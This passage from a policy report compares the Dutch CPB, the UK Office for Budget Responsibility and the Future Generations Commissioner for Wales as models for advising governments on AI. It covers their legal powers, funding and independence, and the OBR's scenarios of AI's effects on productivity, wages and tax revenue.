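A new coalition had asked for a public estimate of its plans, which showed that they would add heavily to the debt in the long run. Parliament's finance committee then sent its questions straight to the bureau, as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen* (2026) shows, so the direct contact that Hasekamp wanted to put on a legal footing was working normally. The first question was about the surplus in the disability insurance funds, and the bureau replied in its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the agreement would add to an existing surplus.

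The law gives ministers a lot of room to interfere with the CPB, but they leave it alone, most likely because they need its figures. A costing is useful to a party only if its rivals and the voters believe it, and a minister who pressured the bureau would destroy that belief for everyone. Parties in government also expect to be in opposition one day, when they will want an honest forecaster at the ministry. An AI advisory body would not start with this protection, because no party would depend on its work at first and its warnings might please nobody. It would therefore need stronger formal rules than the CPB has.

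The CPB also gained this position by doing work that politicians request. Its standing may help its unsolicited studies get attention, but the manifesto costings are not evidence that governments listen to advice they did not ask for.

### What the models leave out

Critics of the CPB have long argued that its models steer politics towards policies whose effects the models can measure. If the models show employment gains from a tax cut but not from better teaching, a party has a reason to prefer the tax cut, whatever its members believe about schools. Parties can also adjust a plan's details until it scores well, so the costing influences what goes into a manifesto as well as assessing it.

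Research and development is a good test of this criticism. In *Kwantificeren economische baten van R&D-beleid*, Adema, Overvest and Verstraten (2023) examined whether the CPB could calculate the productivity gains from policies that promote research. They concluded that the evidence was still too weak for a reliable calculation in a macroeconomic model. Declining to calculate the gains is honest, but it means that a party promising more money for research sees the full cost in its budget figures and no calculated gain in growth.

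The bureau has responded partly by reporting on more than money. In their analysis of the coalition agreement, the CPB and PBL judged whether human capital and the investment climate would be better or worse than in the baseline. They noted, for instance, that the agreement would stimulate scientific research to a limited extent. But they assessed only a table of budget measures and a few added standards on climate and nitrogen, so they left out other plans, such as new standards for housing.

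The CPB also accepts some of the criticism. In its research programme for 2025 to 2027, *Meerjarenonderzoeksprogramma 2025* (2024), it promised to be more open about which models it uses and their limits. It acknowledged that its costings do not normally reflect complexity and uncertainty in the tax system. It also announced a new series, *Perspectief op* ("Perspective on"), which would cover more than the financial and economic side of long-term problems. This is a sensible but incomplete answer, because a second series, meant to help parties with their choices, would again put numbers on policy options using the indicators of *Keuzes in Kaart*.

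In *Het Centraal Planbureau moet zich aan de wet houden*, the economist and former health minister Eduard Bomhoff (2026) argues that the bureau should return to its statute rather than broaden its work. He notes that its first task in the 1947 act is to report on the future size of production "in the widest sense", which he takes to mean the supply side of the economy, from industry and shops to schools and hospitals. On that reading, the act would support a study of AI, since few things could matter more to future production.

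Spending to prepare for advanced AI would probably look bad in a manifesto costing. The cost of a retraining fund or a team that tests AI models is known, but the benefit depends on how far AI develops, which is harder to model than the return on research subsidies. Even parties that do not oppose such spending could leave it out because it would make their figures worse.

### AI in the CPB's work

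As early as March 2021, the CPB assessed AINed, a plan to give the Netherlands a leading position in AI. The plan had twelve parts, from research and education to the use of AI in companies, and a budget of €698 million for its first phase. It was one of fourteen proposals to the National Growth Fund, a public investment fund, that the CPB (2021) analysed to inform the fund's advisory committee. Others had therefore chosen the subject, and the CPB judged whether a particular investment was worthwhile. This was useful, but much narrower than a study of how AI might affect the Dutch economy.

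AI has ranked low among the bureau's declared priorities since 2024. Its 2025 work plan highlights publications from 2024 on inflation, migration, household savings and taxes on top incomes, among other subjects. None is mainly about AI. The closest is a study of economic ties with the United States, which found that these ties give the Netherlands access to advanced American technology but also make it vulnerable. In March 2026 the CPB (2026) gave a presentation to the Social and Economic Council, where employers, unions and independent experts advise the government. Its four headings were geopolitical uncertainty, the economic and budget figures, strategic autonomy together with business dynamics, and the coalition agreement. The bureau may well have covered AI in smaller papers, but it did not present the subject to politicians as one of its main concerns.

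The natural place for it would have been the long-term scenario study of October 2024, *Kiezen voor later* ("Choosing for Later"). The bureau wrote the study as a sequel to its own history of the Dutch economy and presented it to Prime Minister Dick Schoof, so it appears to be fully unsolicited advice. It sketches four versions of the Netherlands in 2050, called Market, Autonomous, Sustainable and Together. Each covers economic development, the labour market, social security, health care, and land use and housing. The bureau aimed to start a debate about priorities, and to show that most choices involve trade-offs and that postponing them risks abrupt and expensive adjustment.

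These scenarios differ mainly in what the country chooses, so a minister can use them to compare a market-minded Netherlands with a more collective one. The CPB's work plan summarizes them without mentioning AI, including how capable it becomes or how quickly firms adopt it. To plan for AI, the minister would also need to know how each version of the country would cope if AI could do much of its office work by 2035, or if AI progress stalled. Bengio and colleagues' three paths for AI up to 2030 would be a better starting point for testing this.

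The CPB's productivity research is closer to the subject. The government made the bureau the Dutch National Productivity Board in 2017, and it now reports on productivity every year. *National Productivity Monitor Netherlands* (2024) found that labour productivity in the market sector fell by 1.4% in 2023, the largest drop since 2000 apart from 2009. The CPB acknowledged that it did not yet fully understand why growth had slowed. Its research programme included a planned survey of the productivity trend and past policies, and *Productivity Growth in the Netherlands* (2025) appears to be the result. This paper reviews 70 years of policy and traces the slowdown mainly to weaker growth within sectors rather than to shifts between them. Because the CPB cannot fully explain the past slowdown, it has good reason to publish scenarios for what AI will do rather than a single forecast.

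The CPB already has many of the tools for an AI scenario. Its debt projections depend heavily on economic growth and interest rates, and it gives a range of possible paths around them. In the coalition analysis, for example, it estimated an 80% chance that debt would exceed 100% of GDP in 2060. Ministers can see from such a range how uncertain the debt is, but not what would happen if AI raised growth and shifted income from wages to profits. Faster growth would lower debt relative to GDP, while the shift in income could reduce revenue from taxes on work. The CPB planned research on the erosion of the tax base and on whether social security will stay affordable, and either project could include an AI scenario.

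The CPB's plans for labour market research mention technology only briefly. The bureau says that the effect of technological developments on the demand for labour is hard to predict, then proposes to study how workers and jobs find each other and what part wages play. It describes the programme as a direction for its research, not a complete list, and the annual work plans can add to it. The published plans give no sign that ministers stopped the CPB from doing more on AI. The director adopts the programme, and the minister could have asked for a study of AI under Instruction 6. The next multi-year programme, for 2028 to 2030, is due in 2027.

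## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)

The OBR, the CPB's British counterpart, has most of its powers in a statute, whereas the CPB works largely under rules that ministers wrote and could rewrite. The OBR has also gone further than the CPB on AI. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which AI halves the share of national income that goes to wages and salaries, and estimated how much tax the government would lose.

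Until 2010 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, was responsible for the official forecasts, and for many years could also decide whether to publish them. Chote (2024), in *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?*, recalls that a Labour government began publishing economic forecasts in 1947 and that Rab Butler stopped in 1951 because he feared they resembled socialist planning and could unsettle markets. Selwyn Lloyd later restarted publication, and Reginald Maudling stopped it again. Publication resumed in 1968, and a 1975 law required the Treasury to publish forecasts for the economy, but not for the public finances.

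Chote, who chaired the OBR for ten years, describes fiscal councils as a remedy for governments' habits of borrowing more on average than they should and spending the proceeds of temporary booms, sometimes because they have persuaded themselves that the boom will last. The coalition government that took office in 2010 created the OBR to make both habits harder to hide. The OBR has about 50 staff.

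### The 2011 act

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR one main duty, "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". Roughly, public finances are sustainable if a government could keep its present policies without debt rising for ever relative to the economy. Each financial year, the OBR must produce at least two forecasts, one assessment of whether the government is meeting its main fiscal target, one review of its own past forecasts and one analysis of long-term sustainability. The WRR has no such standing duty to report.

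Section 5 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it performs its duty, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the yearly products are a minimum, and the OBR can choose to report on other matters relating to the sustainability of the public finances. Its right to give unsolicited advice is therefore broad but limited to that subject. It can study AI as a source of growth or a threat to tax revenue, but it could report on whether AI systems are safe only if it tied the question to the public finances.

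The OBR interprets the theme broadly, and has written about climate damage, pension funds' falling demand for government bonds, and a sudden loss of investor confidence. One of its 2026 scenarios assumes that a major shock hits the economy every nine years on average and adds about 10% of GDP to public debt each time. Its examples of such shocks are the financial crisis, the Covid pandemic and the energy price rises that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The act would allow the OBR to include a failure of AI systems across several industries, but it has not yet done so.

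The OBR has a strong right to information, but only within government. Under section 9 it can see all the information it reasonably needs from ministers and departments, and can require officials to explain it. Other laws on disclosure still apply, so it cannot see confidential information about individual taxpayers. Companies do not have to give it information. This matters little for most fiscal questions, because the tax authority and the spending departments hold the relevant data, but for AI it leaves the same gap in access to company information that the Dutch bodies face.

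Section 8 requires the OBR to publish every report made under its main duty, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury. The WRR can publish a report only after the cabinet has taken note of it. The Treasury does see OBR reports before publication. For the 2026 sustainability report, the OBR gave it a summary six days ahead and the final text four days ahead, and stated in the foreword that no minister, adviser or official had pressed for changes.

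OBR appointments are better protected than those at either Dutch body. The Chancellor appoints the chair and two other members, who together form the Budget Responsibility Committee and make the forecasting judgements. All three appointments need the consent of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of the House of Commons. Members serve five-year terms and may serve at most two. The Chancellor can dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as misconduct or long absence, and only with the Treasury Committee's consent. At least two non-executive members, whom the OBR nominates, monitor its performance and must commission an outside review of its reports at least once every five years.

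The OBR's weak point is its funding. Under the act, the Treasury pays it whatever the Treasury considers appropriate, so the OBR depends for its budget on the department whose claims it checks. The only reassurance comes from a separate document written by the Treasury.

### The Charter and the duty to respond

That document is HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), which sets out the government's fiscal targets and guidance for the OBR. The Treasury can amend it, but must publish any change to the guidance in draft 28 days before laying it before Parliament, and the new version takes effect only if the House of Commons approves it. The guidance can cover matters such as timing, but the act forbids it to prescribe the OBR's methods.

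The Charter partly fixes the weakness in the OBR's funding. It promises the OBR a budget that always extends at least three years ahead and lets the OBR decide how to spend it. A Chancellor who disliked a report could not easily cut the OBR's funds the following spring without breaking a published commitment. But a government with a Commons majority could delete the promise, and could do so more quietly than if it were in the act.

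An amendment to the Charter in January 2022 in effect gave the OBR more discretion over what its annual sustainability report contains, according to the foreword of the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). Until then, its long-term reports had alternated in a fixed rotation between 50-year projections of the public finances and a survey of fiscal risks. The OBR has published a combined report every year since July 2022. The UK government had argued that an annual report would allow a more regular and comprehensive view, with near-term risks and long-term pressures side by side. Under the current Charter, the content of OBR publications is "completely at the discretion of the OBR" once it has met the minimum requirements, and the OBR may start research on its own initiative.

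The Treasury must respond to the sustainability report within a year, while the Dutch Framework Act allows three months. The Treasury nevertheless appears to take its deadline more seriously than the Dutch cabinet takes its own, since it answered the July 2025 report in November 2025. Its reply is also easier to write. A cabinet has to accept, dilute or refuse the WRR's recommendations, but the OBR makes none, so the Treasury can acknowledge a risk without committing to act on it.

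The government has a tougher obligation regarding the OBR's forecasts, which it has adopted as the official ones for the Budget. If it disagrees with them, it must explain why to Parliament. This is close to a comply-or-explain rule, although it applies to forecasts and not to policies.

Since October 2024 the OBR has also been legally required to act when ministers announce measures costing or saving at least 1% of GDP in any year without asking it for a forecast. It must notify the Treasury Committee and publish a costing. The rule, known as the fiscal lock, exempts temporary measures in an emergency, but the OBR can still act if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency. An AI advisory body could have a similar duty, for example if a government signed a very large contract with an AI company without asking for the body's assessment.

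### The bar on alternative policies

Parliament also limited what the OBR may say. It must take account of government policy where relevant but, under section 5, "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". Under the Charter, it should also not comment on the merits of policies. Chote notes that the ban covers opposition parties' policies, so the OBR cannot cost election manifestos as the CPB does.

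The bar has kept the OBR out of arguments over which party's plans are better, and probably helps it keep the confidence of successive governments. It also prevents the OBR from comparing remedies for the problems it measures. In its 2026 report, the OBR observes that existing taxes may not capture AI profits efficiently, and that some commentators have therefore suggested higher taxes on consumption or wealth, or new taxes on AI use. It does not estimate how much any of these would raise.

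The OBR has some latitude. The explanatory notes to the act allow scenarios that do not concern policy, such as a change in the population. The OBR also has to decide what "unchanged policy" means over 50 years, and it publishes projections based on several interpretations. In its main projection, income tax thresholds rise with earnings. In another, they rise with prices, which is the legal default. This draws far more income into tax and leaves debt in 2075-76 at about half the level in the main projection. Readers can learn a good deal about a policy choice from this comparison, even though the OBR presents it as a question of assumptions.

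A tax on AI use would be harder to bring in this way, because no such tax exists and no reading of current policy includes one. The OBR could still show in detail which existing taxes would raise less as AI spreads. It could also publish the size of the revenue gap under different assumptions about where profits end up, including abroad, and leave others to work out how to fill it.

### AI enters the forecasts

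In its July 2025 sustainability report, the OBR mentioned AI as one thing that might raise productivity growth and improve the public finances, but called the size and timing of any gain highly uncertain. The following month, a member of parliament asked the Chancellor about plans to commission the OBR to assess AI's fiscal implications. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, replied on 8 September 2025 that the OBR decides independently what goes into its sustainability report, and quoted the OBR's remark about productivity.

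The answer was legally correct, and it was convenient because it let the Treasury avoid saying whether it wanted the analysis. Discretion allows a body to study subjects that ministers would rather avoid, but it also gives those ministers a reason not to request the work. In this case the OBR took up the subject anyway.

Its first numbers came on 26 November 2025 in OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper that accompanied the Budget forecast. The OBR cut its forecast for medium-term growth in productivity, measured as output per hour worked, from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) reported the OBR's explanation that the rebounds it had expected after recent shocks had not happened. The forecast itself, OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), gave a central estimate that AI would raise productivity growth by increasing amounts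 as firms adopted it, reaching 0.2 percentage points a year by the end of the five-year forecast.

That is a fifth of the productivity growth the OBR expects in 2030, so the government's fiscal plans already depend partly on AI. If the gain did not appear, growth would be lower by two-thirds of the amount the OBR had just cut from its forecast. The OBR also published an optimistic scenario, with productivity growth of 1.5%, partly because of a larger boost from AI, and a pessimistic one, with growth of 0.5%. It judged that over the next five years AI would probably raise productivity less than computers and the internet had before 2008.

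For the longer run, the OBR gives a central estimate that AI could add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8. Growth compounds, so the effect on output after ten years is slightly more than ten times the annual figure:

- At 0.2 points a year, output per hour ends up 1.002¹⁰ times what it would otherwise have been, or about 2% higher.
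- At 0.8 points a year, the multiple is 1.008¹⁰, or about 8% higher.

With a boost of less than 0.1 points, the gain stays below 1%. These figures assume the full boost arrives at once, which the OBR does not expect. If AI's contribution rose in equal steps to 0.2 points by the fifth year and then stayed there, the gain after ten years would be about 1.6%. Even in the optimistic case, most of the benefit comes late. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR expected most of the effects in the second half of the decade.

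Even the top of this range, an extra 8% over ten years, is what a useful general technology might add. It would be very welcome in a country whose productivity grew by 0.6% a year in the 2010s, but it would not transform the economy as systems able to match human experts at most work might. The OBR drew the range from published economic studies and its own analysis, so its figures lag behind the technology by however long economists take to study it.

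### Wages, profits and tax

The July 2026 report considers who would receive the income from AI, as well as AI's effect on growth. Most of the report, however, concerns the cost of an ageing population. In the main projection, public spending excluding interest rises from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 49% in 2075-76, revenue hardly changes, and debt reaches about 300% of GDP. The OBR does not think debt could follow that path, because some future government would have to act first. The report discusses AI mainly in Box 4.1, which examines how it could affect the tax base.

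The UK taxes wages more heavily than profits. On the measure the OBR uses in this box, income tax and National Insurance (a tax on earnings) take an average of 46% of wages and salaries over the period, while taxes on profits take 27%. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of companies, tax revenue would fall even if the economy stayed the same size.

Whether AI will do that is disputed. Drawing on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the OBR describes several effects on income. When AI replaces workers in a task, most of the income from that task goes to the AI's owners. When AI helps workers, both their pay and returns to capital rise, so labour's share of income could rise or fall. AI will also create new kinds of work, which raises labour's share if people do most of it. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace about 10% of the UK labour force and complement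 the work of another 30%.

Total labour income, a broader measure than wages and salaries, has stayed close to 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. The OBR's main projection therefore keeps wages and salaries at 40% of GDP. AI would have to differ from earlier technologies to change this pattern, and the OBR cites a 2024 paper by Drozd and Tavares on how it might. Earlier machines automated work that was already heavily mechanised, whereas AI can automate work that was not.

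The OBR then works through an illustrative case in which wages and salaries fall steadily in importance, from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, while GDP stays on its baseline path. Tax falls from about 38% of GDP to just under 35%, nearly 4 points lower than in the baseline. The effective tax rates account for almost all of this:

| Share of GDP in 2075-76 | Baseline | Reduced wage share |
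|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 40% | 20% |
| Tax on wages and salaries, at 46% | 18.4% | 9.2% |
| Extra profits | 0% | 20% |
| Tax on the extra profits, at 27% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Total tax on this income | 18.4% | 14.6% |

The loss is 3.8% of GDP, which is 20% multiplied by the 19-point gap between the two rates. For comparison, the OBR calculates that to bring debt back to 95% of GDP by 2075-76 in the main projection, a government would need to raise taxes or cut spending by 3.8% of GDP from 2031-32 onwards. The two figures match by coincidence. The OBR compares an adjustment of that size to a new tax as large as corporation tax on onshore companies.

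The OBR acknowledges that the calculation leaves out a good deal. It keeps tax rates fixed, although AI could change how unequal earnings are and governments would probably react. It assumes that existing taxes reach the extra profits, which they would not if the profits went to companies abroad. It includes neither extra spending on unemployment or retraining nor possible savings. Elsewhere in the report, the OBR notes that AI could make health services more productive. In a separate scenario without the usual extra cost pressures, health spending in 2075-76 is lower than in the main projection by more than 4% of GDP. A saving of that size would roughly cover the lost tax, though the OBR says persistent cost control by governments could also achieve it.

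The OBR places its scenario at the upper end of those in the literature, though it cites one by Korinek and Lockwood in which labour's share falls further. The OBR's scenario is less extreme than it looks because it is so gradual. The OBR expects the economy to nearly double in real terms between 2030-31 and 2075-76. With labour's share halved over those 45 years, total real pay would stay about the same instead of nearly doubling. That would be bleak for workers, but a government would have several parliaments in which to adjust its taxes.

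A faster change would be much harder to manage. If the tax loss grew evenly over the 45 years, and interest on the extra debt roughly cancelled out the effect of economic growth on the debt ratio, the lost revenue would add about 85% of GDP to debt by 2075-76. If wages instead fell to 20% of GDP within ten years and stayed there, it would add about 150%. The OBR has not published a fast version. It would be more useful to a ministry preparing for advanced AI, because a slow decline would show up in tax receipts in time for governments to respond.

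### Growth and falling wages together

AI capable of replacing much of the workforce would presumably also make the economy grow faster, but no scenario in the 2026 report combines the two. The reduced-wage scenario has the same GDP as the baseline and is not included in the debt projections. In the higher-productivity scenario, which the OBR justifies partly by the possibility of a larger effect from AI, GDP is almost 17% above the baseline by 2075-76, but tax keeps the same share of GDP.

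The higher-productivity scenario is also modest. The OBR based it on British experience in the decades before the financial crisis, which puts productivity growth about 0.4 percentage points a year above the baseline. The OBR's own range for AI's effect over the next decade goes up to 0.8 points a year. If AI added that much for the full 45 years, output would end up about 43% higher, compared with 17% in the scenario.

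Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. With wages at 20% of GDP, tax takes about 34% of national income instead of 38%, so the economy would have to be about 11% larger than in the baseline to raise the same amount. In the higher-productivity scenario it would be larger still, and real revenue would be about 5% above the baseline despite the lower wage share. Even a gain of 0.2 points a year, the central estimate, would nearly make up the loss if it somehow lasted for 45 years.

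The effect on the public finances would depend on what the government did with the growth. In the OBR's projections for higher productivity alone, debt in 2075-76 is about 180% of GDP instead of 300% if the government holds much of its spending at the baseline level in real terms. If spending keeps pace with the economy, as it broadly has since the war, debt is only slightly lower than in the baseline. With falling wages added, the second case would be worse than the baseline, because spending would keep its usual share of a larger economy while tax revenue's share fell. A government would also find it very hard to hold spending down while half the income that voters used to earn was going to shareholders.

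The OBR would be well placed to model all this. It has a long-term growth model, detailed projections of each tax, and a model, built with the Treasury, in which households of different ages adjust their work and saving to wages and taxes. The growth model would need some changes. In it, the forecaster sets technological progress by assumption, and for fiscal purposes the OBR assumes that each kind of income keeps a fixed share of output. These simplifications are reasonable for studying pensions, but they settle in advance what a government would most want to know about advanced AI, which is how it would affect technological progress and the division of income.

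### The early release and the vacant seat

On 26 November 2025, the OBR mistakenly published the forecast containing its first AI estimates before Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, had delivered the Budget. It was the worst embarrassment in the OBR's history. The OBR apologised, and Reeves called the error "deeply disappointing", according to the BBC. Richard Hughes, who had chaired the OBR since 2020, resigned a few days later.

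The error was a security failure and did not make the forecasts less accurate. But an independent body has few defenders when it makes a mistake, and the OBR had just lowered its view of the country's growth prospects in a difficult Budget. The act's protections do not help much in this situation, because a Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss the chair, but a chair who feels obliged to resign can do so without it.

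More than seven months after the chair's resignation, the OBR apparently still had no permanent replacement. Only two people, David Miles and Tom Josephs, signed the July 2026 report for the Budget Responsibility Committee, which should have three members. Under the act, a vacancy does not invalidate the OBR's work, but there is no deadline for filling one. A government could therefore weaken the committee by delaying a nomination, although nothing suggests that this was why the post stayed vacant.

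The OBR nevertheless published its annual sustainability report in July 2026, with its most detailed treatment of AI so far. The law required it to analyse sustainability whatever its circumstances, and AI was by then hard to leave out. A body that relied on its chair's enthusiasm to pick new subjects might well have put a speculative one aside in such a year.

### How far the remit should grow

The OBR's reputation has led several groups to propose giving it more responsibility. Before becoming Chancellor, Reeves suggested that the OBR alone should decide when a government may suspend its fiscal rules, and economists at the Institute for Government agreed. Economists at two other think tanks, the New Economics Foundation and the Social Market Foundation, wanted a committee of experts within the OBR to decide how much the government should borrow, much as a Bank of England committee sets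 interest rates.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute that generally admires the OBR, warned against both ideas in an article for *The Times*. It argued that such questions only look technical. There is no agreed definition of an economic crisis, and a definition written in advance can fail. Hughes and others had proposed suspending the rules when interest rates were close to zero and the economy had plenty of spare capacity. In autumn 2022 energy prices soared while interest rates were above zero and rising, so that test would have left the government unable to borrow for energy subsidies. If the OBR could use its discretion instead, campaigners would press it to declare a climate emergency, for example. How much to borrow depends on what one generation owes the next, which the IFS thinks elected politicians should decide.

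The current Charter follows the IFS's reasoning on suspension. The Chancellor decides whether to suspend the fiscal rules, but must first ask the OBR how severe the shock is, and must justify the decision to Parliament. The OBR must also send its assessment to the Treasury Committee, so a Chancellor who acts against that assessment has to do so publicly.

None of this counts against letting the OBR analyse more subjects, because the IFS was objecting to experts making decisions. A scenario about AI and wages takes no decision away from Parliament, which can ignore it. The OBR already has the discretion to publish a scenario with fast growth and falling wages next July.

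It is less clear whether to lift the bar on alternative policies. A government facing a shrinking tax base would benefit from impartial estimates of what a tax on AI use, consumption or wealth might raise, and the CPB has shown that a fiscal council can cost rival plans without losing the parties' trust. But somebody would have to choose which taxes to cost, and that choice would help to set the political agenda. Analysts also cannot control the consequences of publishing official numbers. Chote quotes Alec Cairncross, then head of the Government Economic Service, as saying in 1969 that "an official forecast becomes in the act of publication a plan". People would be likely to treat an official estimate of the revenue from an AI tax as a plan, and they might do the same with an official estimate of the jobs AI will eliminate.

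Parliament could reduce these risks with a narrow exception that let the OBR cost alternatives only when the Treasury Committee asked for them. Elected politicians would then choose the options. However, the work would be requested advice, and it would take staff away from subjects that the OBR had chosen itself. With about 50 people, the OBR has few staff to spare. The director of the CPB, a larger bureau, raised much the same concern about taking on new duties.

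The OBR's lack of expertise in AI limits it more than the law does. In the foreword to its 2026 report, the OBR thanks some thirty departments, institutes and individual experts, including specialists on health, pensions, migration and defence. It names neither an AI company nor the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. That is understandable in a report mainly about ageing, but it means the OBR's view of AI comes largely from economists. Several of the studies on jobs that it cites date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

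The OBR could fix this without becoming an AI institute. It already takes its population projections from the Office for National Statistics and concentrates on what they imply for tax and spending. A body with technical staff could supply scenarios for AI capabilities and adoption in the same way, and at least one proposal for such a body is modelled on the OBR.

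## The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Unlike the OBR, which measures fiscal risks and may not recommend policies, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales makes few forecasts but has wide freedom to make recommendations to councils and hospitals as well as ministers. Israel and Hungary created commissioners for future generations earlier, but the Welsh law that created the post also gave public bodies long-term duties. Sophie Howe was the first Commissioner, from 2016 to 2023. Derek Walker succeeded her and will serve until 2030.

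### Duties on the whole public sector

Most of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 took effect in April 2016. The Act applies to 55 public bodies, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh parliament). These bodies include the Welsh ministers, every local authority and health board, the national museum and the tax authority.

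The act sets seven goals. Wales should be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each public body must choose "well-being objectives" that contribute as much as possible to all seven goals, publish a statement explaining how it will meet and pay for those objectives, and report on its progress every year. It must also take account of five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involving the public. After a Senedd election, the Welsh Government has six months to publish its own objectives.

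Ministers must also set national indicators, currently 50, and report on them annually. The Auditor General for Wales examines whether public bodies apply the act when they set and pursue their objectives.

Ministers must publish a Future Trends Report on likely economic, social, environmental and cultural trends within twelve months of an election. The Commissioner and the local boards that plan public services together must take account of it. Ministers cannot skip the report, but because the duty falls on the government itself, they decide which trends to emphasise, including any that reflect badly on their policies. The Welsh Government published the first two reports in 2017 and 2021, and the second covered AI. The next is due by May 2027.

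### Advice, reviews and recommendations

The Commissioner's general duty is to act as a guardian of the interests of future generations and to monitor how far public bodies meet their objectives. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025*, the Commissioner can promote good practice, carry out research, formally review how a body applies the act, and advise public bodies and anyone else whose work may contribute to the goals. The Commissioner can do all of this without a request from ministers, but these powers do not include blocking a decision, fining a public body or changing a budget. The act places no duties on private companies.

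The formal review, under section 20 of the act, is the strongest of these powers. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow its recommendations. A body can decline if it has a good reason or prefers another course, but it must publish its response and explain why. This is a comply-or-explain rule for policy advice, and neither the OBR nor the Dutch bodies have one. Howe used the power to review public procurement and the Welsh Government's own application of the act.

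The Commissioner must also publish a Future Generations Report a year before each Senedd election, setting out what public bodies should do better. As the act is worded, the comply-or-explain rule covers recommendations from a formal review, but not those in the Future Generations Report. Walker therefore had to ask public bodies to reply to the 2025 edition. By July 2026, 50 of them (89%) had replied.

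### Appointment and money

The Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years, which is longer than a Senedd term, so a Commissioner will normally work with more than one government. The ministers consult the responsible Senedd committee before making the appointment, but the committee gives only an opinion, whereas the Treasury Committee at Westminster can refuse consent to an OBR appointment.

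The funding is less secure. The Welsh Government pays for the office, and Walker described the arrangement in evidence to the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) on 9 February 2026. Each year the office submits an estimate of what it needs, often after ministers have reached draft conclusions on the budget. It then gets a standard 2% increase, regardless of the estimate. It learns its budget one year at a time, while the Treasury has promised the OBR at least three years' notice. When eight more public bodies came under the act in 2024, the office received no extra money to support them.

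The office can raise money elsewhere, provided it makes no profit. It has raised £2.9 million over nine years, or about £320,000 a year, mainly by charging sponsors for places on a leadership programme for young people. One committee member asked whether this distracted from the Commissioner's core work. Walker said it did not, and that the office might also start charging organisations outside the act for training. A bigger concern is that the sponsors include the Welsh Government, Public Health Wales and the environmental regulator, all of which the Commissioner monitors, though the sums are probably too small to matter much. An advisory body on AI that covered its costs by selling places on a similar programme to AI companies would have a more serious conflict of interest.

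### The 2025 report and the government's answers

Walker published his *Future Generations Report 2025* in late April 2025, timing it to influence the parties' manifestos for the May 2026 Senedd election. It contains 50 recommendations, on subjects from river pollution to school meals. The Welsh Government responded to 46 of them, and the other four were addressed only to other public bodies.

Jane Hutt, the cabinet secretary for social justice, gave the first response on 17 July 2025. She laid the report before the Senedd with a long account of existing policies, and promised to consider each recommendation in the autumn (Hutt, 2025). Walker told the committee in February that the government's response "could've been stronger". He had raised this with Hutt, who agreed to look again at some of the answers.

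Hutt published the final response on 24 March 2026, almost eleven months after the report and about six weeks before the election. (The Dutch cabinet took about as long to answer the WRR on AI.) The Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026) gives every recommendation a label and a short explanation. Counting the labels gives this result:

| Answer | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 | Make public supply chains free of deforestation by 2028: a procurement tool already alerts buyers to the risk |
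| Accepted | 12 | Set up an expert team to attract private finance for nature: work under way with the Commissioner's office |
| Accepted in principle | 12 | Keep responsibility for the act with the First Minister: it stays with another minister until the election |
| Considering for the future | 12 | Introduce a Culture Bill: a matter for the next Senedd |
| Not applicable | 3 | Set up a commission on AI: an advisory group and guidelines already exist |
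| Rejected | 1 | Ring-fence money for prevention |

The government adopted or accepted 18 recommendations (39%) and accepted another 12 in principle (26%). It labelled only one as rejected, but its explanations show less agreement than its labels. All three "not applicable" answers are refusals. One of these recommendations was that public bodies set their budgets against the national indicators, and the government replied that it does not require this because it might limit flexibility. The explanations for the six "adopted" recommendations describe laws, plans or tools already in place, some of them older than the report. The government had announced one of the six, a programme to reduce health inequalities, a month before Walker recommended it.

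The coming election was a common reason for not committing. Nine of the 46 explanations refer to it, to the next Senedd term or to a later government. For instance, the government accepted a recommendation on restoring rivers but declined to promise long-term funding because that would bind its successors. This is constitutionally proper, but it shows a weakness in the timetable. A report published a year before an election can shape manifestos, but the government receiving it has little time left and a good excuse to leave difficult questions to the next one. The next government does not have to respond to the report, so the Commissioner has to ask again.

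### The request to ring-fence prevention

The Welsh Government rejected only one recommendation outright, Recommendation 44, which asked it to ring-fence funding for prevention and increase it over time. The Commissioner's report calls cuts to prevention budgets "an act of collective self-sabotage", because the health service then has to treat illnesses it could have avoided. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that diabetes accounts for £1 of every £10 the health service in Wales spends, and that most cases of type 2 diabetes are preventable. Preventive work is easy to postpone because its benefits arrive years later, while hospital patients need treatment now. A ring-fence would stop managers from spending the money on more urgent needs. The Senedd's Finance Committee, the NHS Confederation and Sport Wales supported the idea.

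The government gave two reasons for refusing. It argued that reserving money for one purpose reduces public bodies' freedom to set their own budgets, and that separating out prevention fairly is difficult and could undermine preventive work paid for from other budgets. The first reason only describes what a ring-fence is meant to do. The second is stronger, because much of what a health service does is partly preventive. A clinic that helps diabetics control their blood sugar treats one illness and prevents several others. If the law protected only some of this spending, managers might classify other spending as preventive to protect it, or cut whatever was left unprotected.

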